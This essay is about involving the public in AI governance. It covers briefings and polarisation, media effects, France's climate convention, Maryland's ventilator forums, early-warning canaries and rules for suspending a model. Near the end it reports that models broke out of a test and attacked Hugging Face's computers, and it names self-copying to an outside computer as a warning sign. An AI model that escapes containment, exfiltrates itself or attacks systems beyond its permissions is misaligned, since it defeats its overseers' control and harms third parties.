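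Cultural outlook made little difference among people who had read only the definition. Among those who also read the extra paragraphs, an estimated 86% of people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 23% of people who favoured equality and collective action. Both groups had read the same text, but they appear to have noticed different parts of it, depending on how they already felt about business and regulation.

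A follow-up experiment attributed the arguments to fictional experts whose photographs and publications hinted at their values. The division grew when an expert who seemed to share people's values made the argument they were inclined to accept, and an expert who didn't made the opposing one. It weakened when the experts took unexpected sides. Anyone choosing speakers could therefore do more to reduce division by inviting a business-minded conservative who wants strict AI rules and a left-wing campaigner who doesn't than by inviting two neutral professors.

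The participants read alone for a few minutes and answered immediately, so the experiments are weak evidence about people who spend days discussing an issue with those who disagree. They do show that people can learn more about an issue without their opinions moving closer together. An organiser who hands out a fair briefing but holds no discussion afterwards could make a group more polarised.

Americans do not yet seem as divided by party on AI as they are on climate change, and large majorities across the parties want more control over it. Partisan coverage could change that. If one audience associates AI risk with China and censorship by the left, and another associates it with racism and powerful companies, one could see a proposal for government testing as protection and the other could see it as a threat. Allaham and colleagues measured differences in coverage but did not test whether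 those differences divide readers.

### News, entertainment and expectations of AGI

*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's expectations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It uses cultivation theory, which holds that people who consume a lot of media gradually come to see the world as the media portray it. The theory separates factual estimates, such as how soon AGI will arrive, from attitudes and feelings. The paper's subtitle describes "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment, so organisers should probably ask about the two separately.

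An association like this can't show that the media changed anyone's mind. People who already expect AGI soon may look for news about it. Software engineers' work might lead them both to read more AI news and to expect faster progress, which would produce a correlation even if the news had no effect. The same caution applies to a survey of 1,000 American adults about the 2024 election, in which worry about AI misinformation was associated with watching television news but not with using tools such as ChatGPT.

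Questioning the same people twice gives better evidence than questioning them once. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a national sample of Americans twice in 2020 and found that following technology news predicted how their support for AI changed between the surveys. The news came before the change, although something else, such as a new job, could still explain both people's news habits and their change in support. When describing AI in their own words, people who followed technology news were also more likely to mention social progress, and more likely to mention AI getting out of control. This suggests that news can widen the range of arguments people have in mind.

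If people who follow AI news have different expectations from people who don't, a consultation needs to recruit both, even if the link is only a correlation. Anthropic's public constitution project recruited only people who read the news.

### The dispute over alarm

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that catastrophic warnings about AI obscure its strain on power grids, its water use, the exploitation of workers and the taking of data. It adds that fear of an unprecedented threat shifts authority from democratic debate to industry insiders, and that licensing and other costly rules may protect large laboratories from smaller rivals. Other critics fear that repeated talk of doom will make people panic or give up.

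Defenders of alarming coverage reply that well-founded warnings inform people, who can't prepare for a danger nobody mentions. Their best historical example is "mad cow" disease. In 1990 Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed his young daughter a beefburger to show that beef was safe. Six years later the government acknowledged that the disease had probably passed to people, and it has since killed almost 180 in Britain. The reassurance left the public unprepared, contributed to a later panic, and damaged trust so badly that officials struggled to persuade people that GM food was safe.

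The evidence that news about extinction risk crowds other harms out of the debate is weak. Experiments at the University of Zurich found no consistent drop in concern about present harms after people read extinction headlines. The record among institutions is mixed. Catastrophic risks took up three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit in 2023, but President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns on AI bias, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. Worldwide, half the articles on AI harms covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. Only 2% covered environmental harm, so critics are right that journalists neglected it, but extinction stories were probably not the reason.

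The claim about large companies is partly right. Ryazanov and colleagues found that leaders and experts became more prominent in coverage after ChatGPT. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles. Companies clearly benefit from being the main source, whether they promise cures or warn of disaster, but that doesn't mean catastrophic warnings lead to rules that favour them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller rivals don't have to meet them.

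The relevant measure for this complaint is whether people give reasons. A warning from Altman or Amodei may be both self-interested and correct, and readers can judge it only if the article explains the argument and the evidence. None of these content analyses counted how often articles did this, though that count would be more useful than the number of frightening words.

Panic and fatalism should show up as unstable opinions or a loss of interest in the subject. So far there is little sign of either. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between 2025 and June 2026, although individuals could have changed their minds in both directions. In Roniger's experiment, readers of a frightening article were slightly more likely to say they would look for information and talk to others. But one article is very different from years of frightening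 news, and none of these studies followed the same people long enough to see whether worry turned into resignation.

The defenders' claim that warnings inform people is just as poorly tested. If it is right, people who follow coverage of AI dangers should do better on a knowledge quiz, but these studies didn't include one. The GM tomato question suggests that a huge amount of coverage can leave basic knowledge unchanged. But most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and people can't reason about an incident they have never heard of. The argument against staying silent about AI dangers seems stronger to me than the argument for alarming coverage.

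### What journalists and organisers can do

Journalists could have avoided most of the distortion in the Clifford story by including Clifford's caveats. The headline "AI may soon help people build weapons, says Sunak adviser" would still have been striking, and the article could have said that two years was a fast estimate and that experts disagreed. Reports of an incident, like briefings, should separate what a model did from what experts think it means.

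The choice of sources matters as much as the wording. Vicsek and colleagues' results suggest that reporters should quote at least one person with no stake in the product, which rules out academics who are developing it. Similarly, reporters covering a warning could quote someone who accepts the facts but draws a different conclusion. Editors could also keep specialist reporters on a story once politicians become involved, which is when British newspapers most needed them in 1999. Mentioning what governments could do about a danger may reduce fatalism, but this needs testing.

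Organisers of a consultation can stop news coverage from determining the result. They could ask participants at the start which AI stories they have seen, and then work through one of them together, comparing the original source, the headline and a critic's reply. This would take about an hour and would teach participants to check later stories themselves. If a major incident happens during the consultation, holding an extra session with experts who have opposing views would be better than ignoring it.

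They also need a comparison group, like the ones in Stanford's October poll. Suppose support for a pause in AI development rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 57% in the comparison group. Seven of the 12 points probably came from the news or other events that month, and five from the consultation. If the groups are small, those five points could also be due to chance.

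## Turning public advice into decisions and emergency rules

A consultation can change nothing if nobody is required to respond to it, even when it recruits well, briefs people fairly and allows for the effect of the news. Cambridge's council turned its review board's report into an ordinance within seven weeks, but governments that ask for comments on AI often don't explain what they did with them.

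### What should happen after people have spoken

Advice needs a named recipient with power over the decision, such as a minister, a regulator or a company's board. "The government" is too vague, because each department can assume that another will reply. The recipient also needs a deadline for replying, which organisers should announce before the consultation starts.

The reply should deal with each proposal separately and give a reason for every rejection, because the reason affects what campaigners can do next. If the recipient lacks the legal power to act, campaigners can try to change the law. If the proposal costs too much, they can look for a cheaper version. If the recipient disagrees with the proposal, campaigners may have to wait for an election. Someone other than the recipient should check a year or two later whether the accepted proposals came into effect.

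The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a system like this since 2019. It must debate what its randomly selected assemblies recommend and explain any refusal, and a standing council of citizens follows up. France's assembly was far more famous, but the rules for responding to its recommendations were much looser.

### France's promise on climate

President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how France could cut its greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They formed the Citizens' Convention on Climate, which held seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and cost about €6.7 million. Grist reports that Macron pledged to send its final proposals to parliament, put them to a referendum or sign them directly into law, "without filter".

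He could keep that promise on his own only for measures that needed no new law. Parliament can amend whatever a president sends it, and voters can reject it in a referendum. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) calls the exercise a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep.

The convention submitted 149 proposals on 21 June 2020, according to CESE, the official advisory council that organised it. Eight days later Macron rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and explained why. He committed to the other 146, according to IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*.

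Ministers and parliament then changed many of the 146 proposals. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. Members had also asked for a pause in the rollout of 5G mobile networks until someone had assessed the effects on health and the climate. Of their proposals, this was the most similar to a pause in AI development. Macron had not listed the 5G pause among his refusals, but the government auctioned the frequencies that autumn anyway. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

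### Why the counts differ

Researchers disagree about how much of the convention's advice France followed. In June 2021, Courant counted how much had been followed. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) counted again four years later in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* and found a larger impact than people generally assumed.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted with changes | Neither |
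|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Timing explains part of the gap. Courant could assess only a bill and the government's own measures, because parliament had not yet passed the climate law. By 2025 France had had four more years to act, although it might have adopted some of the later measures without the convention.

How modified proposals are counted matters even more. Using the same 2025 figures, a minister could claim that the government had implemented 71% of the proposals, and a critic could claim 20%. Bourdeaud and Ollivier, in *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, use a strict standard and count only 15 proposals, or about a tenth, as effectively implemented. A flight ban with a shorter limit than proposed could be a compromise or a defeat, depending on how many flights it stops.

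All these counts also give every proposal the same weight. Bourdeaud and Ollivier point out that the members saw their measures as a single package, so dropping one could weaken the others. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. If the regulations would have cut emissions most, even 71% overstates the government's response. A better measure would be the share of the proposals' expected emissions cut that the government kept, though it would need a lot of modelling.

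The convention still had some influence of its own. Several of its recommendations were new to the established political debate, so the government was not just picking policies it already had.

The French government responded more to detailed recommendations, and Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens' Assemblies in Member States* (2021) also concludes from the French case that concrete, actionable recommendations have an impact. An AI assembly would probably do better with ten detailed proposals than with 149. Its members could also state which proposals depend on one another and which changes to a proposal would amount to rejecting it. This would prevent much of the argument over how many proposals were adopted.

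### Setting limits before an emergency

France's government had years to respond, but officials in an AI crisis might have days. They would need existing rules that already incorporate the public's advice.

The August 2026 essay *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly help write those rules. Specialists would still diagnose the incident, and officials would choose the response within the limits set beforehand. An assembly would then review their conduct.

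This division seems sensible, since it involves citizens when there is time to deliberate. But the essay doesn't explain what legal force the limits would have, what officials should do in an unforeseen emergency, or whether the same people would set the limits and conduct the review. A newly drawn panel would be better for the review, because people who wrote a rule may be reluctant to find fault with it.

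### Artificial canaries

Limits agreed in 2027 could soon be out of date, so someone has to decide when the public should look at them again. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose watching for early signs of major changes in AI, much as coal miners used canaries to detect bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose an event of concern, and ask experts from several fields what AI would have to achieve first.
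2. Have the experts map these milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second.
3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block everything after them. These are the canaries.

One of their examples is voter manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. If the campaigners said that voters stop talking to accounts they realize are automated, language experts would map the advances that could make such accounts convincing. An advance that made several others possible would be a canary.

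Cremer and Whittlestone's other example is AI that matches an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. From interviews with 25 experts, they identified three possible canaries, including flexible memory. They drew this map themselves to illustrate the method, so it is not a tested forecast.

The paper proposes that when a canary, or early warning sign, appears, citizens and experts discuss it together. Public attention and money for deliberation are limited, and a specific development gives people something concrete to talk about. However, the proposal doesn't require anyone to convene a panel or respond to its advice.

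Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that the experts' map may be wrong, that publishing it could speed up the research it describes, and that the method assumes a delay between the warning and the event, which may not exist. They published in early 2021, and within two years ChatGPT was holding convincing conversations with millions of people. A citizens' assembly could have finished by then if it had started when the paper came out, but might not have if it had waited for an obvious sign.

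They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. That makes sense for monitoring, which is fairly cheap, but holding a French-style convention after every false alarm would be very expensive. Governments could use a low threshold for asking experts to investigate and a higher one for convening the public. The higher threshold would have to be something observers can check. Two experts could argue for months about whether a model has "flexible memory", but they could agree much faster on whether it had copied itself to an outside computer.

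Warning signs are also useless if companies don't report them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and keeping the option of shutting systems down. It assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

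### Maryland's ventilator forums

Maryland's pandemic preparations come close to a real test of these ideas. Between 2012 and 2014, a team led by Johns Hopkins held 15 half-day forums on who should get a ventilator if hospitals ran short. Elson, Gwon and colleagues report in *Getting Real* (2021) that 324 people took part, in eight forums for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers. Participants read about imaginary pandemics, heard basic medical facts from experts and, in moderated discussions, weighed six principles for choosing between patients.

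People could reason about an emergency that had not happened. Many began by opposing the removal of a ventilator from one patient to save another, but about half of the participants had changed their minds by the end of the day. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *When there are too many patients, what's ethical* (2020) reports that participants found the questions distressing and that researchers struggled to convey that such a disaster could really happen. Organisers of a panel on loss of control over AI should expect the same difficulties.

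The researchers used the results in a framework they completed in 2017. Hospitals revised it in 2020, and in 2022 an ethics network, the hospitals, and groups representing disabled and older people agreed on a new version. The public's principles had very different outcomes.

| Principle | Share of participants who ranked it first | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most years of life | 37.6% | Reduced to whether a patient would probably live a year | Same one-year test | Dropped |
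| Favour those likely to survive the illness | 31.2% | Main principle | Main principle | Main principle |
| Favour those of most value to others | 17.2% | Dropped, except for a credit in pregnancy | Considered for intensive-care beds, then rejected | Dropped, except for a credit in pregnancy |
| Favour those who have lived through fewer stages of life | Not in the top three | Tie-breaker | Removed | Not used |

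There were good reasons for some of these changes. Participants themselves worried that counting future years would penalise people whose life expectancy was lower because of racism and poor health care. The experts rejected "value to others" because bioethicists generally oppose giving key workers priority in this way. The hospitals removed stages of life because lawyers, including those in the governor's office, warned that using it could amount to age discrimination (Ehmann, Zink and colleagues, 2020, *Operational recommendations for scarce resource allocation in a public health crisis*). An AI panel should have legal advice from the start, so that it doesn't spend time on rules that a court would strike down.

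### What happened in 2020

The researchers sent their framework to Maryland's health department in 2017, and the state did nothing with it. On 5 March 2020 the governor declared a catastrophic health emergency. Ropes & Gray's *Key Considerations for COVID-19 Emergency Triage Policies in Maryland* (2020) explains that state law allowed the governor to order rationing procedures, but he had not done so.

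Hospitals had to fill the gap. Four large hospital systems, later joined by a fifth, used the 2017 framework to write a working plan, meeting once or twice a day for the first six weeks. They shared drafts with the governor's office, which put the plan on hold until the state needed it. The hospital systems also asked a group of ethics specialists not to circulate a draft, because they feared hospitals would use different versions. At one small hospital, the director of chaplaincy had to search for information about what to do if supplies ran out.

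Because the state had not adopted the plan, no official body could receive comments on it. The ethics network arranged for the hospitals to hear directly from advocates for disabled and older people. In August 2020 it asked the governor to publish the plan and appoint a statewide committee to oversee rationing decisions. It had received no reply when Elson and colleagues wrote their account.

Several of them belonged to that network, so they were judging a dispute they had taken part in. The governor also reasonably gave priority to adding enough beds and equipment to make rationing unnecessary. Maryland never had to use the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Maryland's lack of official rules was not unusual. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found published guidance in only 26 states.

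The forums were still worth holding because they gave hospitals a tested set of arguments to start from in March 2020, which the hospitals could not have produced in a few weeks. But the forums had no official recipient obliged to reply, and three years of inaction lost most of the advantage of starting early. The emergency declaration was a very clear warning sign, but it led to less public discussion.

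One idea in the hospitals' plan could be used in AI rules. Rationing of ventilators would start when a hospital had only 10% of them left, a trigger that staff could check by counting. Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022) supported a state-appointed committee to review rationing decisions afterwards, without punishing anyone, but this was still only a recommendation ten years after the first forums.

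### A worked example: suspending a model

Suppose a model used by millions of people breaks out of a test and attacks other companies' computers, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's in July 2026. Nobody yet knows whether the version on sale could do the same, and the government wants to suspend it. A year earlier, an assembly could have helped write the rules for such a suspension.

The strength of evidence needed to suspend a model depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suspension is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is greater than C ÷ (s × L), where C is the cost of the suspension, L is the harm from a disaster and s is the share of that harm the suspension would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that a suspension costs £100 million a day, a disaster would cost £20 billion, and the suspension would prevent all of it. A one-day suspension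 is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, but a ten-day suspension is worthwhile only if it is above 5%, so a longer order needs better evidence.

| Length of order | Who decides | Evidence required | Chance of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | Head of a public safety agency | A credible report of a warning sign on an agreed list | 1.5% |
| Up to 30 days | A minister, with the agency's written advice | Tests showing that the danger may affect the version on sale | 15% |
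| Up to 90 days | A court | Evidence that the company has had a chance to challenge | 45% |

If people had already copied the model elsewhere and the suspension could prevent only half the harm, each percentage would double. A 90-day order would then be justified only if the chance of disaster were at least 90%.

Citizens could say how many needless suspensions they would accept to stop one disaster, without having to estimate any of these probabilities. If officials suspended models at a 1.5% probability of real danger, they would do so needlessly about 66 times for each time the danger was real. At 15%, they would do so about six times. Citizens could also decide whether hospitals should keep access during a suspension, and which powers the order must never include, such as reading users' conversations. Specialists would write the list of warning signs.

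The calculation doesn't work for extinction. If L is almost infinite, the slightest suspicion justifies a suspension of any length, which is the kind of reasoning that Cremer and Kemp feared governments would abuse. The order should therefore expire automatically after a fixed time, whatever the result of the calculation. Officials should not be able to renew it on the same evidence, and any suspension beyond 90 days should require a new law.

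Within two months of the order ending, a newly drawn panel could review whether officials had kept to the limits. It would see the order, the company's reply and as much of the evidence as was safe to share. It should judge officials on what they knew at the time, since a suspension can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to be real. The courts would decide on compensation.

To avoid Maryland's problem, parliament would have to enact these rules before an emergency, and the agency would have to publish them and practise using them. If a panel's report stayed in a ministry's files, it would not give officials any powers or limit what they could do.

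### The United Nations and the citizens' track

Rules about AI also need international agreement, and two sets of talks in 2027 could take account of public advice. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due to meet in New York, and Switzerland will host a separate AI summit. The Global Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 2,000 participants, according to Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. Participants discussed AI's opportunities, digital divides, safety and human rights. Beforehand, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned that the meeting must not become two days of scripted national statements.

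The Citizens' Track on AI, the coalition that wants public deliberation built into these talks, published its white paper on the Dialogue's opening day. It proposes combining local community assemblies with deliberation across borders. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a "docking point" that would connect the assemblies to global forums, so that communities could send in views and receive answers. The proposal is modelled on a citizens' track on climate launched at the COP30 conference in 2025.

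The campaign has some contact with officials. A section of the Swiss foreign ministry helped hold its first workshop, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The Dialogue's co-chairs also invited written submissions. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) urged the co-chairs to make use of the public's desire to be included.

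But the commitments so far come almost entirely from the campaigners. About 30 organisations support the citizens' track, and none of them is a government. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) shows that the track was still looking for money in May, and in September its organisers were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The white paper calls for a commitment to public participation, which suggests that the UN had not made one. So even if a global assembly were well run, no one would be obliged to reply to it.

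### Britain's G20 presidency

The other opportunity is Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on his four guardrails, which include human control of AI. He has committed only to trying to negotiate one. The G20 works by consensus, so President Trump, who has dismissed such guardrails, could block or weaken the text. G20 declarations are also not legally binding.

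Burnham's guardrails would keep people informed about the risks, and Britain could also ask them what they think. A panel as quick as South Korea's, which took about three months, could start in early 2027 and finish by the summer. It could advise which terms Britain should insist on and which it could trade away. Burnham would be the named recipient of its advice and could publish his reply before the leaders met. This would be achievable because it needs only one government's agreement, but it would not make the compact global or democratic.

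### Cost, accountability and global representation

France's convention cost about €45,000 per member, and a global assembly would also have to pay for interpreters and long-distance travel. That is a lot to spend on advice that a government may ignore. The expense is easier to justify if the government has promised to reply and the members are deciding something lasting, such as the limits on emergency powers. Maryland's half-day forums are a cheaper model for narrow questions.

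Accountability is a more serious objection, because voters cannot remove the members of an assembly and already have elected politicians to represent them. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, list this among the arguments against consulting the public on pandemics. They also mention that the public may become frustrated if officials can't show how people's views affected policy. Both problems are smaller if parliament votes on the assembly's proposals, so that voters know whom to blame, and explains any changes it makes. A company that adopts an assembly's advice has no equivalent accountability to the public unless a regulator checks what it does.

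A small group may be unable to represent the whole world fairly. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, they could expect about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and only four Americans, even though many of the leading AI companies are American. Most small countries would have nobody in the group, and there would be a 43% chance of having nobody from Britain. Reserving places for each country would prevent these gaps, but it would give people in small countries much more weight than people in large ones.

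People's values also differ by place. When researchers repeated the Maryland exercise with 30 people in Central Texas, participants shared the concern for fairness but put much more emphasis on family. If two American states differ noticeably, a single global panel could easily miss differences between continents.

Community assemblies would capture more of this variety, but only from communities that have the time, money and interest to hold them. This is self-selection again, by groups instead of individuals. The citizens' track could reduce it by paying for assemblies in randomly chosen places, whether or not anyone there had asked for one.
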